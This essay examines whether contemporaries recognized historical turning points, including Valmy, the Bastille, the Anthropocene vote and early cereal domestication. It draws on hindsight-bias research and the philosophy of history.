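# Did People Recognize Historical Turning Points While Living Through Them?

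## What counts as recognizing a turning point

A historical turning point is a change after which a society follows a lastingly different course. Common examples are the start of farming, the arrival of printing in Europe, the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of the nuclear age. People living through these changes did not know how they would turn out, but they may still have recognized that something large was under way. Whether they did affects how far to trust present-day claims that a new development, such as artificial intelligence, is a change of the same order.

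The four cases span roughly 11,500 years. People in the Near East began to cultivate wild cereals roughly 11,500 years ago, and the shift from foraging to farming took several thousand years. Johannes Gutenberg finished printing his Bible with movable metal type in Mainz around 1455. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and historians conventionally date it from about 1760 to 1840. The nuclear age has two possible starting dates: December 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms could split, and 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

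*Turning points* (2008), a short essay on historical explanation, applies the term to anything people do, decide or undergo that sets later history on a very different course. This definition combines contingency, meaning that things might have gone on as before, with path dependence, meaning that once the new pattern has set in, it is much harder to return to the old one. The essay offers the New Deal, the American reform programme of the 1930s, as a candidate because it constrained later governments' choices. The definition suits a law or a battle better than it suits farming, which people adopted gradually, so "change" is a safer word than "event". Whether a change qualifies also depends on what happens afterwards, which is why the philosopher Arthur Danto held that no witness could know an event's full significance. Witnesses can still judge whether they are living through a turning point,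 and later readers can check that judgment.

### Four grades of recognition

People who argue about whether contemporaries "knew" often conflate four things: foreseeing a change, noticing it as it happens, judging that it is large, and understanding where it leads.

A copyist in a German town in 1470 who grumbles about losing schoolbook orders to a new printer on his street has noticed printing. If he sees it only as a cheaper way of doing his own job, he has not judged it a major change. His neighbour might call the press the greatest invention of the age but expect it to make all of Christendom more obedient to the pope, in which case she has seen that it is important but misunderstood it. These stages of recognition don't have to come in a strict order, since someone who never expected the press can grasp its importance once it has arrived.

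For changes that people did come to judge large, the recognition lag is the time between the start of the change and the first datable statements of that judgment. If a change began in 1700 and the earliest such statement dates from 1740, the lag is 40 years. This figure is uncertain because it depends on the starting date chosen and on whose words survive. For the nuclear age, the choice between 1938 and 1945 changes the lag by more than six and a half years. An early statement may also come from one unusual person whose neighbours took decades longer to recognize the change. Nobody can calculate a lag for farming from such statements, because the first farmers left no writing.

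### Hits, misses and false alarms

A judgment about importance can go right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Contemporaries hailed it as a turning point | Contemporaries did not |
|---|---|---|
| It proved to be one | Hit | Miss |
| It did not | False alarm | Correct dismissal |

"Contemporaries" here means people alive during the change, judged only by what they said or did before its outcome was known. *Turning points* describes a false alarm in South Vietnam. When Nguyen van Thieu took office in 1967, people talked of a new era, but the old policies continued and the country moved closer to a Communist victory. Correct dismissals are by far the largest group and the least visible, since hardly anyone records the thousands of events that people rightly treated as ordinary.

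Two measures summarize the table. Recall is the share of real turning points that people recognized at the time. Precision is the share of events hailed as turning points that proved to be so. Suppose a century contains 10 real turning points, and people hail 100 events as turning points, 5 of them correctly. Recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and precision is 5 out of 100, or 5%. The same people can therefore seem fairly perceptive or nearly always wrong, depending on whether we look at the 10 real turning points or the 100 events they hailed.

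Even with a precision of 5%, the announcements are informative. If the same century contains 10,000 events that people might have hailed, a randomly chosen event has a 0.1% chance of being a real turning point, while an event that people hailed has a 5% chance, fifty times higher. The overall share of correct judgments is a poor measure of recognition. These people were right about 9,900 of the 10,000 events, or 99%, but a person who dismissed every event would have been right 99.9% of the time while missing every turning point.

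Recall and precision both depend on how many people must have called an event a turning point for it to count as hailed as one at the time. If one pamphlet is enough, recall rises and precision falls sharply, because someone has said this about almost every event. A stricter rule, such as requiring a majority of newspapers or survey respondents, has the opposite effect. Comparisons between cases therefore mean little unless they use roughly the same threshold.

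Most discussions of the subject start from a list of famous turning points and consider what people said about each one at the time. This method can uncover misses and, if the list is a fair one, support a rough estimate of recall. It cannot reveal false alarms, because the list includes only events that proved important. Estimating precision requires starting with everything that people hailed as a turning point at the time and following each item forward. Few collections allow this. The US State Department's cables come close, because officials marked them for urgency and secrecy when sending them and historians sifted them decades later.

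The difference between precision and recall matters to anyone weighing a claim today that an event is a turning point. They don't yet know whether the claim is right, so they need precision, the share of such claims that proved correct. If recall is high, they can only infer that an event nobody calls a turning point is somewhat less likely to be one.

### Why the date of a statement matters

Statements made after an outcome are poor evidence of what people thought before it, mainly because of hindsight bias. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the founding experiments on this bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

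Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an obscure historical event or a clinical case. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains; the British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The students then put a probability on each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff assigned them at random to five groups. One group read the passage alone. For each of the other four he added a final sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so that three groups out of four received a false report. In the English-speaking sample, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were these:

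| Outcome | Students who heard no outcome | Students who heard that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every outcome looked more likely to the students who believed it had happened, including the three that had not. This was true in all 24 comparisons Fischhoff made across the passages, with an average increase of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome students heard also affected which facts they thought mattered. Hebrew-speaking students who had heard of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who had heard of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those who had heard no outcome.

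This first experiment does not by itself prove an error because, as Fischhoff conceded, learning how a war ended can legitimately teach a reader something about how likely that ending was. The second and third experiments rule out that explanation by asking for the estimates people would make without knowing the outcome. In the second, students were told an outcome and asked to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome still averaged 9.2 points above those of students who had not been told. The effect was uneven, and for the Gurkha war the estimates of a British victory barely differed (29.4% against 29.8%), which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error.

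The third experiment is closest to what historians do. Students had to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Guessers who had been told that the British won thought the others had given a British victory a 39.4% chance; guessers who had been told nothing thought 26.4%. Someone who similarly overestimates how likely an event seemed to people in the past will think they should have seen it coming, and will count too many of them as having missed it.

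Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed attempt, which the catalogue credits to Pinto in 2024, also measured depression. Its summary is worded so much like the summary of Seda and colleagues' study that the two may use the same data.

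These tests used one design, in which people read short passages about events they had no stake in. The wider literature is more favourable to Fischhoff, at least by his own account. His review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports the bias in many experimental and real-world settings and finds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Some evidence suggests that people can do better when the question changes. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first answered with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.9%, then 49.2% when the instructions asked for foresight, although they already knew the outcome.

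The most telling result for memoirs comes from a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their forecasts. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. They were misremembering numbers they had written down a few months earlier, while a memoirist may be recalling what they thought thirty years ago.

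A historian can avoid that problem by counting only statements dated before the outcome. This rule is harder to apply to slow changes like the Industrial Revolution, because no single day settled the outcome. In those cases, a historian can at best date each statement and ask how much had already happened by then.

### Goethe at Valmy

The best-known remark of this kind fails the test. In 1792 the poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe accompanied the Prussian army as it invaded revolutionary France. On 20 September the French held their ground at Valmy, and the invaders soon retreated. In his account of the campaign, Goethe writes that a gloomy circle of men asked him that evening what he thought. He says he told them that a new epoch in world history began from that place and that day. In the English version that The Spectator printed in 1848, he added, "you can all say that you were present at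 its birth."

Goethe published his remark about the battle of Valmy in 1822. Steer (1955), in *Goethe's Social Philosophy*, dates the writing to 1820–1822 and notes that Goethe drew much of the military narrative from other people's accounts. Goethe said he had burned his own notes. By then he had seen the Revolutionary Wars and the rise and fall of Napoleon. In a letter of June 1822, quoted by Horn (1982) in *Der Frankreichfeldzug 1792 im Zeugenbericht Goethes*, he admitted that he could not banish the ghosts of the intervening thirty years while he wrote. He also knew that the revolutionaries had later started their new calendar from 22 September 1792, two days after the battle. The match between that date and his remark suggests insight only if he made the remark in 1792.

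According to *Goethe à Valmy et Christoph Friedrich Cotta*, Cotta, a German supporter of the Revolution and the brother of Goethe's publisher, wrote the sentence about a new epoch in 1792, without the ending about having been there. If that is right, the remark is a real example of someone recognizing a turning point at the time, but that person was Cotta, not Goethe.

Goethe's letters from the campaign are better evidence than his memoir, and they show that a person can reach one grade of recognition without another. On 10 September he still wrote of the coming entry into Paris, so he did not foresee the defeat. On 27 September, a week after the battle, he told a friend that he was glad to have seen it all with his own eyes and could say, whenever people spoke of "this important epoch", that he had played a very small part in it. He therefore judged the events important at the time, though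 he put it much more mildly than in the famous sentence. On 15 October he wrote that Europe needed a thirty years' war to see what would have been sensible in 1792. The wars went on, with a few interruptions, for twenty-three years. His remark may show that he understood what was happening, but it may equally have been the exasperation of a tired man on a miserable retreat.

Even letters written before an event can be hard to judge as evidence that people saw it coming. Horn also cites a letter of 1781 in which Goethe compared the moral and political world to a great city riddled with underground passages and sewers, where the ground might one day give way. He wrote it eight years before the Revolution, but a reader who knows about 1789 will pick that letter out of the correspondence, much as Fischhoff's students seized on the officers' caution once they had heard that the British won. To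 judge the warning, we would need to compare it with the others that Goethe and his friends wrote in those years, including any about collapses that never came.

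## Philosophical arguments that significance cannot be known at the time

Even if Goethe did say at Valmy that a new epoch had begun, he could not have known it that evening. Most of the Revolution's consequences still lay ahead, and without them he would have been wrong. Several thinkers have argued that the same is true of every witness to a turning point, though they differ, sometimes widely, over what contemporaries can know.

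### Danto's ideal chronicler

Arthur Danto gave the best-known version of the argument in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what goes on in other people's minds, but does not know the future. The chronicler writes everything down as it happens, without mistakes.

Danto then used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that describe one event by referring to a later one. An example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". In May of that year Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and a secretary out of a castle window, and the revolt grew into a war that lasted until 1648. The chronicler can record how each man fell and what each attacker was thinking. He cannot write that a thirty years' war has begun, because nobody in 1618 knows how long the fighting will last. Likewise,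 he can record Isaac Newton's birth on the day it happens, but he cannot describe it as the birth of a famous scientist.

A narrative sentence is true only if the later event it mentions happens, so the chronicler never has grounds for writing one. Historians need such sentences to say why an event mattered, so even a perfect record of the moment leaves out much of the event's significance. Danto thought nobody could ever describe an event completely, since later events keep making new descriptions true. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper critical of him, quotes the line that to describe an event completely is "to locate it in all the right stories", and some of those stories have not happened yet.

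"This was a turning point" is a narrative sentence because it refers to the lasting change in a society's course that followed, so Danto's argument applies to it. According to *Danto's Dialectic*, his wider target was the "substantive" philosophy of history, which tries to say what history as a whole amounts to. He thought its proponents claimed a kind of historical knowledge that violated the conditions for having any. Someone who declares with complete certainty that a turning point is under way makes the same mistake on a smaller scale, by describing the present as if looking back on it.

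*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two obstacles to explaining an event's significance at the time. Danto discussed only the first, that the significance depends on things that have not happened yet. When an animal population splits in two, for instance, nobody can say whether a new species has begun to form, because that depends on what happens over many generations. The second obstacle, which some of his followers added, is that people lack the necessary concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching for fossils in the rocks of Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. Neither man noticed the scored rocks and heaps of glacial debris all around them. Darwin later wrote that the valley's history was at least as plain to see as that of a burnt-down house. The evidence was already there and nothing further had to happen, but he lacked the idea that a glacier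 had made it.

Only time removes the first obstacle, but someone can remove the second by thinking of the right concept, even while the event is still going on.

### Abbott and Blumenberg on when a turn exists

The sociologist Andrew Abbott (1997) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Concept of Turning Point*, arguing that a turn exists only once a new course has lasted. A real change of direction and a temporary deviation can look identical at first, and only later events distinguish them. *Turning points* adds that only something with a fairly stable pattern of development can have a turning point. A turn therefore needs a stable period before and after it, and someone living through it has seen only the first.

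Economists face this problem whenever they date a recession. In the United States, a committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when each recession began and ended, and it waits until it is confident that the economy has changed direction. In September 2010 it announced that a recession had ended in June 2009, fifteen months earlier. For larger changes, Abbott's criterion requires people to keep watching but sets no obvious limit on how long. When the Bourbon kings returned to the French throne in 1814, a royalist could still have argued that the Revolution had been a twenty-five-year detour.

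The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1920–1996) wrote in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* that "there are no witnesses of epochal breaks" (translated by Hoekema, 2023, in *The Epochenschwelle of ‘analogia entis’*). He thought the boundary between epochs was imperceptible, with no obvious date or event to mark it. As Zill (2017) explains in *Der springende Punkt der Interpolation*, Blumenberg believed that people attribute such a change to Copernicus, Descartes or Luther because they want to believe that individuals make history.

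Blumenberg looked for the start of the modern age by comparing two thinkers on either side of it. Nicholas of Cusa (1401–1464), a cardinal, was still trying to protect the medieval picture of the world. Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burned in Rome in 1600, was sure he had left it behind. Weidner writes in *Transitions, Thresholds, Traditions* that the two sometimes made nearly identical statements, but Blumenberg read them as pointing towards different ages. He placed the threshold somewhere between the two men and held that a historian can find it only by interpolating between them.

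Zill objects that this implies more precision than is justified. A doctor who draws a fever curve from a few temperature readings can assume that the patient also had a temperature between those readings, and that a thermometer would have shown it. But concepts do not change continuously in this way, and nobody can say what the smallest step in such a change would be.

Blumenberg's evidence also supports a weaker claim than his slogan. People seem not to notice a gradual change of outlook as it happens, though some realize afterwards that it has happened. Bruno believed he had crossed a threshold, and he said so within about 140 years of Cusa's death. Blumenberg himself held that people in the modern age were the first to understand their own time as an epoch. This evidence has little bearing on changes with a sharp beginning, such as the bombing of Hiroshima.

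### What a witness can still judge

These arguments support the claim that nobody can establish at the time that an event is a turning point, which is true given what the term means. But people can give something a sensible probability long before they know whether it is true, so it does not follow that contemporaries' judgments of importance are little better than guesses, though the two claims are often made together.

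The American recession shows the difference. In September 2009, a year before the committee's announcement, Ben Bernanke, chair of the US central bank, said the recession was very likely over. He had good evidence and was right, but he did not know that the recession was over, and a relapse could have proved him wrong.

A well-informed observer in Prague could have reasoned the same way. Spain's truce with the Dutch Republic was due to expire in 1621. The king of Bohemia also had one of the seven votes that elected the Holy Roman Emperor, so powers far from Prague cared who held the Bohemian crown. Someone who knew both facts had reason to give higher odds of a long, wide war than someone who knew only about the defenestration. *What did Danto show?* holds that in such cases further contemporary information adds nothing to explanatory knowledge. That may be true of a confirmed explanation,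 but more information can still improve a person's estimate of the odds. The paper judges the practical importance of Danto's argument to be negligible, since everyone already accepts that an unsettled matter cannot yet be confirmed.

Later readers can check such probabilities. If an observer gives each of 50 events a 20% chance of being a turning point, and 10 of them are, the observer has judged the overall rate well without knowing which 10 it would be. How well people do this is an empirical question, and researchers have tested Danto's claim statistically using American diplomatic cables.

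The reply has a limit, because people can give a probability only to something they can describe. The philosopher Louis Mink, a sympathetic reader of Danto, pointed out that we may predict that a famine will cause migration without being able to predict how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. An event can be foreseeable under a vague description but not under a precise one, so judging that a change is large should be easier than understanding where it leads. Almost anyone can predict that "this will matter a great deal", but a more precise forecast may need concepts that nobody has yet. Darwin, for example, could not have given odds on a glacier in 1831, because the idea had not occurred to him.

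Political scientists sometimes avoid this difficulty by defining turning points differently. *Study of Critical Junctures* deals with moments when institutions are fluid and notes that other writers call these moments turning points. People living through such moments can often tell that things are fluid. But the old order may return, so a list of these moments would include many that changed nothing lasting.

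### The Bastille in July 1789

In politics, people's judgment of an event can also help determine what the event becomes. The historian William Sewell (1996) argued this about the fall of the Bastille in *Historical events as transformations of structures*, which he reprinted in his book *Logics of History*.

On 11 July 1789 Louis XVI dismissed Jacques Necker, a minister on good terms with the new National Assembly, and began to surround Paris with troops. Parisians started to arm themselves. On 14 July a crowd took thirty to forty thousand muskets from the Invalides, a military institution, then marched across Paris to the Bastille to get powder for them. Nearly a hundred attackers died. The crowd found seven prisoners inside, four of them forgers. Jacques Godechot, whose account Sewell mainly follows, thought the bloodless seizure of the Invalides had been the decisive military action,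 since it showed that the king could not rely on his troops to resist the Parisians.

The Assembly was meeting at Versailles and did not celebrate. Its minutes call the report "disastrous news" and record that all discussion stopped. The next day the marquis de Sillery warned that the bloodshed had driven the people to a fury that would be hard to stop. He and his colleagues feared the violence would strengthen the king. By 16 July, however, the king had ordered the troops away and recalled Necker. That morning the deputy Mounier described the joyful welcome a delegation had received in Paris and told the Assembly that the city had earned its liberty by its courage.

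On 20 July a conservative deputy, Lally-Tolendal, proposed condemning political violence, and others protested that this would cover the men who had taken the Bastille. One of the objectors, an obscure Breton, warned against confusing riots with "legitimate and necessary revolutions". On 23 July, by Sewell's dating, a Paris crowd murdered two officials and paraded their heads. Even the conservative Malouet, who wanted the killing to stop, now contrasted such crimes with "a national insurrection against despotism". In nine days the deputies had gone from dread to treating 14 July as the founding act of a new order.

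The deputies also changed the meaning of "revolution". Before that summer, the word meant any great change in the affairs of a state, and it could equally have described the king's own move against the Assembly. By 23 July the deputies had connected crowd violence with the sovereignty of the people, two ideas they had previously kept separate. A revolution could now be a rising in which the people rightfully replaced a regime. On the evening of 14 July, Danto's chronicler would have lacked this concept as well as knowledge of the future. The deputies soon had the concept, but they still could not know whether the new order would last, and they were judging from little more than a week of royal retreat.

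Sewell's definition accounts for some of the agreement between what contemporaries said and what historians now say. He defines a historical event as a branching sequence of occurrences that contemporaries recognize as notable and that durably transforms the structures of social life. A change that nobody noticed would not count, so by this definition contemporaries can never miss a historical event. The slow spread of farming might not qualify. Sewell grants that the definition leaves ambiguities, and he says he chose the Bastille partly because he knew the period well, without claiming that it was typical.

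His study cannot show how often such judgments are right, because he started from a case that succeeded. He notes that breaks in routine happen every day and mostly come to nothing. A fight in a bar usually ends when the bouncer throws someone out. If one man is white and the other black, it might instead draw in the police, set off a city-wide riot and permanently embitter race relations. Someone watching the fight would still be right to expect it to end with the bouncer throwing someone out.

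Naming the event mattered in 1789 because political power depends partly on what people accept as legitimate. When the deputies approved the violence of 14 July, they gave later crowds reason to think they too could act for the nation. The deputy Buzot said that citizens might have to take up arms again if despotism returned. People's opinions of wild wheat or uranium could not change the plants or atoms in this way, but could affect how much land or money people committed to them.

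### Koselleck and the expectation of new epochs

If the German historian Reinhart Koselleck (1923–2006) was right, the deputies who spoke of a new order drew on an expectation that had only recently become common. In *Futures Past* (1979) he contrasted people's "space of experience", meaning the past as they remember and use it, with their "horizon of expectation", meaning what they think may come. He argued that for most of European history, people's expectations stayed close to their experience. Villagers assumed that their children would live much as they did, and scholars studied ancient history for practical lessons because they expected similar situations to recur. The one enormous change Christians expected was the end of the world. Koselleck thought expectation and experience diverged between about 1750 and 1850, when educated Europeans began to expect a future unlike anything in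 the past.

Koselleck opened the book with Albrecht Altdorfer's 1529 painting of Alexander the Great's victory over the Persians in 333 BC. Altdorfer carefully recorded the numbers of combatants and dead on the armies' banners but left out the year. His Persians look like the Turks who besieged Vienna the year he painted it. Koselleck took this to mean that Altdorfer did not see the ancient battle as belonging to a different age from his own. A person with that sense of time would probably not have described a new machine as the start of an era.

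The history of the word "epoch" fits this account. "Epoch" comes from a Greek word for a halt, and astronomers used it for a fixed point for measuring time. According to Zill, it came to mean a whole period only towards the end of the eighteenth century. When Goethe wrote of "this important epoch" a week after Valmy, he may still have meant a decisive moment.

If Koselleck is right, silence before about 1750 is weak evidence that people failed to notice a change. Sewell, summarizing the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, observes that people can recognize an event only where it breaks their culture's expectations. A merchant of 1480 who never wrote that printing had opened a new age may have thought it unimportant, or he may have been astonished by it and praised it as a gift from God. If historians count every such silence as a failure to notice, they will underestimate the share of turning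 points that people recognized at the time. They can reduce the error by looking for signs of recognition that do not require the idea of an epoch, such as petitions, bans, large investments and plain expressions of amazement.

The thesis implies that once talk of new eras became ordinary, people could use it with little conviction and about almost anything. A declaration made in 1900 is therefore probably weaker evidence that the speaker recognized a turning point than a similar one made in 1500. As people identified a larger share of the real turning points, a smaller share of their declarations may have been right, even if nobody became any worse at judging events.

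Koselleck's thesis describes a society's usual habits, and it has exceptions. In the twelfth century the Calabrian abbot Joachim of Fiore taught that a third age, that of the Holy Spirit, would follow those of the Father and the Son, and some of his followers expected it in 1260. Some medieval Christians could therefore conceive of a new age within history. A writer's silence about the importance of an event is most informative when the writer used such language about other things. Someone who saw a new age in a comet or the election of a pope, and who knew about printing but never gave it the same importance, probably did not consider printing a major change.

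### The vote on the Anthropocene

By 2024, geologists already had a concept for the change they were living through. They had argued for over two decades about the "Anthropocene", a proposed epoch in which human activity leaves a dominant mark on the Earth. They had to decide whether to declare that the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, had ended and that they were living in the next one.

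The Anthropocene Working Group, which a branch of the International Commission on Stratigraphy had set up in 2009, proposed starting the new epoch in 1952. It chose as its reference point the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario, where the yearly layers show a sharp rise in plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests. The proposal went first to the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, a panel of about twenty specialists in the last 2.6 million years. The panel rejected it by 12 votes to 4, with a few abstentions, in a vote that ended in early March 2024. The panel's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, disputed the validity of the vote, but the International Union of Geological Sciences, the parent body, upheld the result later that month.

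Supporters argued that the middle of the twentieth century offers the kind of signal a geological boundary needs, one that appears almost everywhere at nearly the same time. Besides the plutonium, they pointed to plastics, fly ash from power stations and nitrogen from fertilizer. They also argued that the surge in population, energy use and emissions after 1950 had pushed the planet out of Holocene conditions, and that many of the effects would last thousands of years.

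Opponents replied that people had been altering the planet long before 1952, by clearing forests, farming and burning coal, and that these changes reached different regions at different times. A single recent date would exclude most of that history. Several preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser category that includes the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago and needs no single starting date. They also objected to basing an epoch on only 72 years.

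Only that last objection resembles Abbott's argument that a turn must last before it exists. The complaint about farming and coal implies instead that the change began well before the proposed date and that the working group was late in marking it. The vote is therefore poor evidence that experts cannot judge their own time. Many opponents of the new epoch accepted that humans had transformed the Earth, but disagreed about when the change began and what kind of unit geologists should use for it.

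Some of the consequences were also unusually predictable. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so geologists in 2024 could be confident that the plutonium layer in an undisturbed lake bed would stay detectable for tens of thousands of years. They had no comparable way to predict whether later geologists would regard it as a boundary.

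## Physical remains: the beginning of farming

The people who first grew cereals in the Near East left seeds, tools, houses and graves but no writing, which appeared in the region only about six thousand years later. Archaeologists can work out much of what these people did, and from that a little of what they must have noticed. Someone who saves part of a harvest to sow the next year knows that seeds grow into plants and expects to be around to eat the crop. Archaeologists can't tell from charred grains whether the person who sowed them saw sowing as a minor convenience or as the start of a new way of life.

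The remains also show how fast things changed, which limits what any witness could have seen. If a crop changed too little in fifty years for anyone to detect, no farmer noticed the change. But evidence of rapid change doesn't show that people thought it important, because a village that discussed it constantly would have left the same seeds as one that never mentioned it.

### How harvesting changed wheat and barley

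Wild wheat and barley scatter their own seed. When the ear ripens, it shatters into small arrow-shaped units called spikelets, which slip through the surface litter into the soil. Occasionally a mutation produces a plant whose ear stays whole. Such a plant does badly in the wild because its seed stays on the stalk, but harvesting favors it. By the time people cut the crop, ordinary ears have already dropped some of their grain, so intact ears supply more than their share of the harvest. If people sow grain from that harvest, the next year's field contains slightly more non-shattering plants.

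In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) list late harvesting, yearly sowing from household stores and, later, regular use of sickles among the habits that favoured cereals whose ears do not shatter. People could have had all these habits without wanting a different kind of wheat. An ear that shatters leaves a smooth scar on the spikelet, while threshing an intact ear leaves a jagged one. Archaeologists count the two kinds of scar at a site to estimate what share of the crop had stopped shattering.

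Botanists long expected cereal domestication to be quick. Field experiments had suggested that 20 to 200 years would be enough. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) contrasts that range with about 3,000 years in the archaeological record. Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox had already contradicted the older expectation in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006). According to Science News' *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*, they examined 804 fragments of wheat ears from four ancient villages in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria. The oldest village had no domesticated wheat, one about a thousand years younger had a little, and later ones had progressively more. Shattering wheat was still common in the fields some 2,000 years after non-shattering wheat appeared.

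Michael Purugganan and Dorian Fuller then combined data on 11 species from 60 sites in *Archaeological data reveal slow rates of evolution during plant domestication* (2011). The crops had changed about as slowly as wild species do under natural selection, although most models were built on the assumption that human selection would be much stronger.

Researchers who agree that domestication was slow still disagree about how long it took. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, estimate that the loss of shattering took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years. A later paper, *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet*, gives 3,000 to 4,000 years for wheat and barley, but this figure also covers the increase in grain size.

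They also differ over how steady the change was. Earlier estimates came from fitting a single straight line to the data. Allaby and colleagues objected that climate, tools and habits could hardly have stayed the same for several millennia, so they estimated the strength of selection separately for pairs of sites. Selection in wheat and barley was strongest between 8500 and 7500 BC, but even then it was weak. For barley the advantage rose above 0.3% a year, so non-shattering plants left about 1,003 offspring for every 1,000 left by the others. In the northern Levant, roughly modern Syria and its surroundings, the advantage passed 0.5%.

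### About one percentage point per generation

Suppose that non-shattering plants took 2,000 to 3,000 years to go from almost none of the crop to almost all of it. With 25 years to a human generation, that is 80 to 120 generations. The share rose by nearly 100 percentage points in that time, so it gained between 0.8 and 1.25 points per generation, or about one. The other estimates give these figures:

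| Estimate | Duration in years | Human generations | Average rise per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older field experiments | 20–200 | 1–8 | 12.5 points or more |
| Fuller and colleagues | at least 2,000–2,500 | 80–100 | 1–1.25 points |
| Allaby and colleagues | about 3,000 | 120 | 0.8 points |
| *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* | 3,000–4,000 | 120–160 | 0.6–0.8 points |

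A trait like this spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. With a constant advantage of 0.3% a year, its share of the population takes about 3,000 years to rise from 1% to 99%. At its fastest, the share rises about two percentage points in 25 years.

If the share of non-shattering ears rose by one percentage point per generation, it might go from 40% to 41.6% while a woman harvested barley from the age of 15 to 55. If she counted 100 ears at the start and another 100 at the end, chance alone would make the two counts differ by seven points or more about a third of the time. She would need to count roughly 7,500 ears each time to detect the real rise clearly. Slow growth is similarly hard to detect in economic statistics.

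Grain size would not have helped an early farmer much in noticing that barley was becoming domesticated. At el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan, Whitlam and colleagues measured barley grains from two periods of settlement. Wild barley from about 9400 to 8700 BC had grains averaging 2.40 mm across, while domesticated barley from more than a thousand years later averaged 2.47 mm. Within each period, the larger grains tended to have grown in wetter conditions, so if a farmer noticed large grains, the cause was quite possibly a wet year or a damp patch of ground.

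She could see many other things, such as the sowing, the full store, the occasional ear that did not break, and the neighbours who still lived mainly by gathering. But the landscape may have looked much as it had in her grandmother's day. Weeds from early Near Eastern sites suggest that people did not yet till the soil every year. Fuller and colleagues report that the oldest preserved rice fields in China were less than two metres across, and that people in the millet-growing north began thinning the forests only millennia after domesticated millet was widespread. A child born into an early farming village probably took sown barley for granted. It is hard to imagine what physical remains could show that anyone foresaw where farming would lead.

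### Could people have done it quickly and on purpose?

These conclusions depend on the slow estimates, which not everyone accepts. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, argue that the scars are an unreliable guide in wheat. Emmer, one of the first wheats people grew, carries two copies of the main gene for shattering, in different parts of its genome. The whole ear holds together if mutations disable both copies, but if a mutation disables only one, the top half shatters and the bottom half doesn't, so the same ear leaves both smooth and jagged scars. The mix of scars at a site may therefore depend on when people harvested or how hot the spring was. After a heatwave in April 2021, the three researchers found large stands of half-shattered emmer on Mount Gilboa in Israel.

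This would also have made the trait easier to spot. Fully intact ears are so rare in the wild that Peleg and his colleagues searched for twenty years without finding one. Half-intact ears survive better, and a gatherer could have picked them out and sown them deliberately. That fits a rival account of domestication, in which people domesticated plants deliberately and quickly in one small region. If that account is right, a farmer may have seen her crop change within her lifetime.

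The objection weakens the figures for wheat, but it explains a mixture of scars better than it explains a rise over thousands of years. To produce such a rise, harvest dates would have had to drift in the same direction for most of that time, or the second mutation would have had to spread slowly, in which case much of the change was still slow. The objection is also weaker for barley, because a single mutation can keep the whole ear intact, although some crosses shatter only partly. Barley is the best documented Near Eastern cereal. According to Allaby and colleagues, its ears were almost all wild before 9500 BC and up to 30% non-shattering at a few sites by 9000–8500 BC, and some sites reached 100% only after 7400 BC.

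The case for slow change also has a weakness, because no known settlement lasted through the whole process. Researchers therefore have to combine evidence from sites that may have had different crops and customs. At el-Hemmeh, for instance, the barley could have changed at any speed during the twelve centuries between the two periods of settlement. Slow change still seems more likely, and this is clearer for barley than for wheat.

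### Denmark, where the farmers came from elsewhere

People who already farmed brought farming to most of Europe. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, a study of ancient DNA from 56 people, describes population turnover in almost every region. One exception was the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine, where the same population continued for 4,000 years. For someone already living in a place the farmers reached, the change would have been very different from the gradual change in barley.

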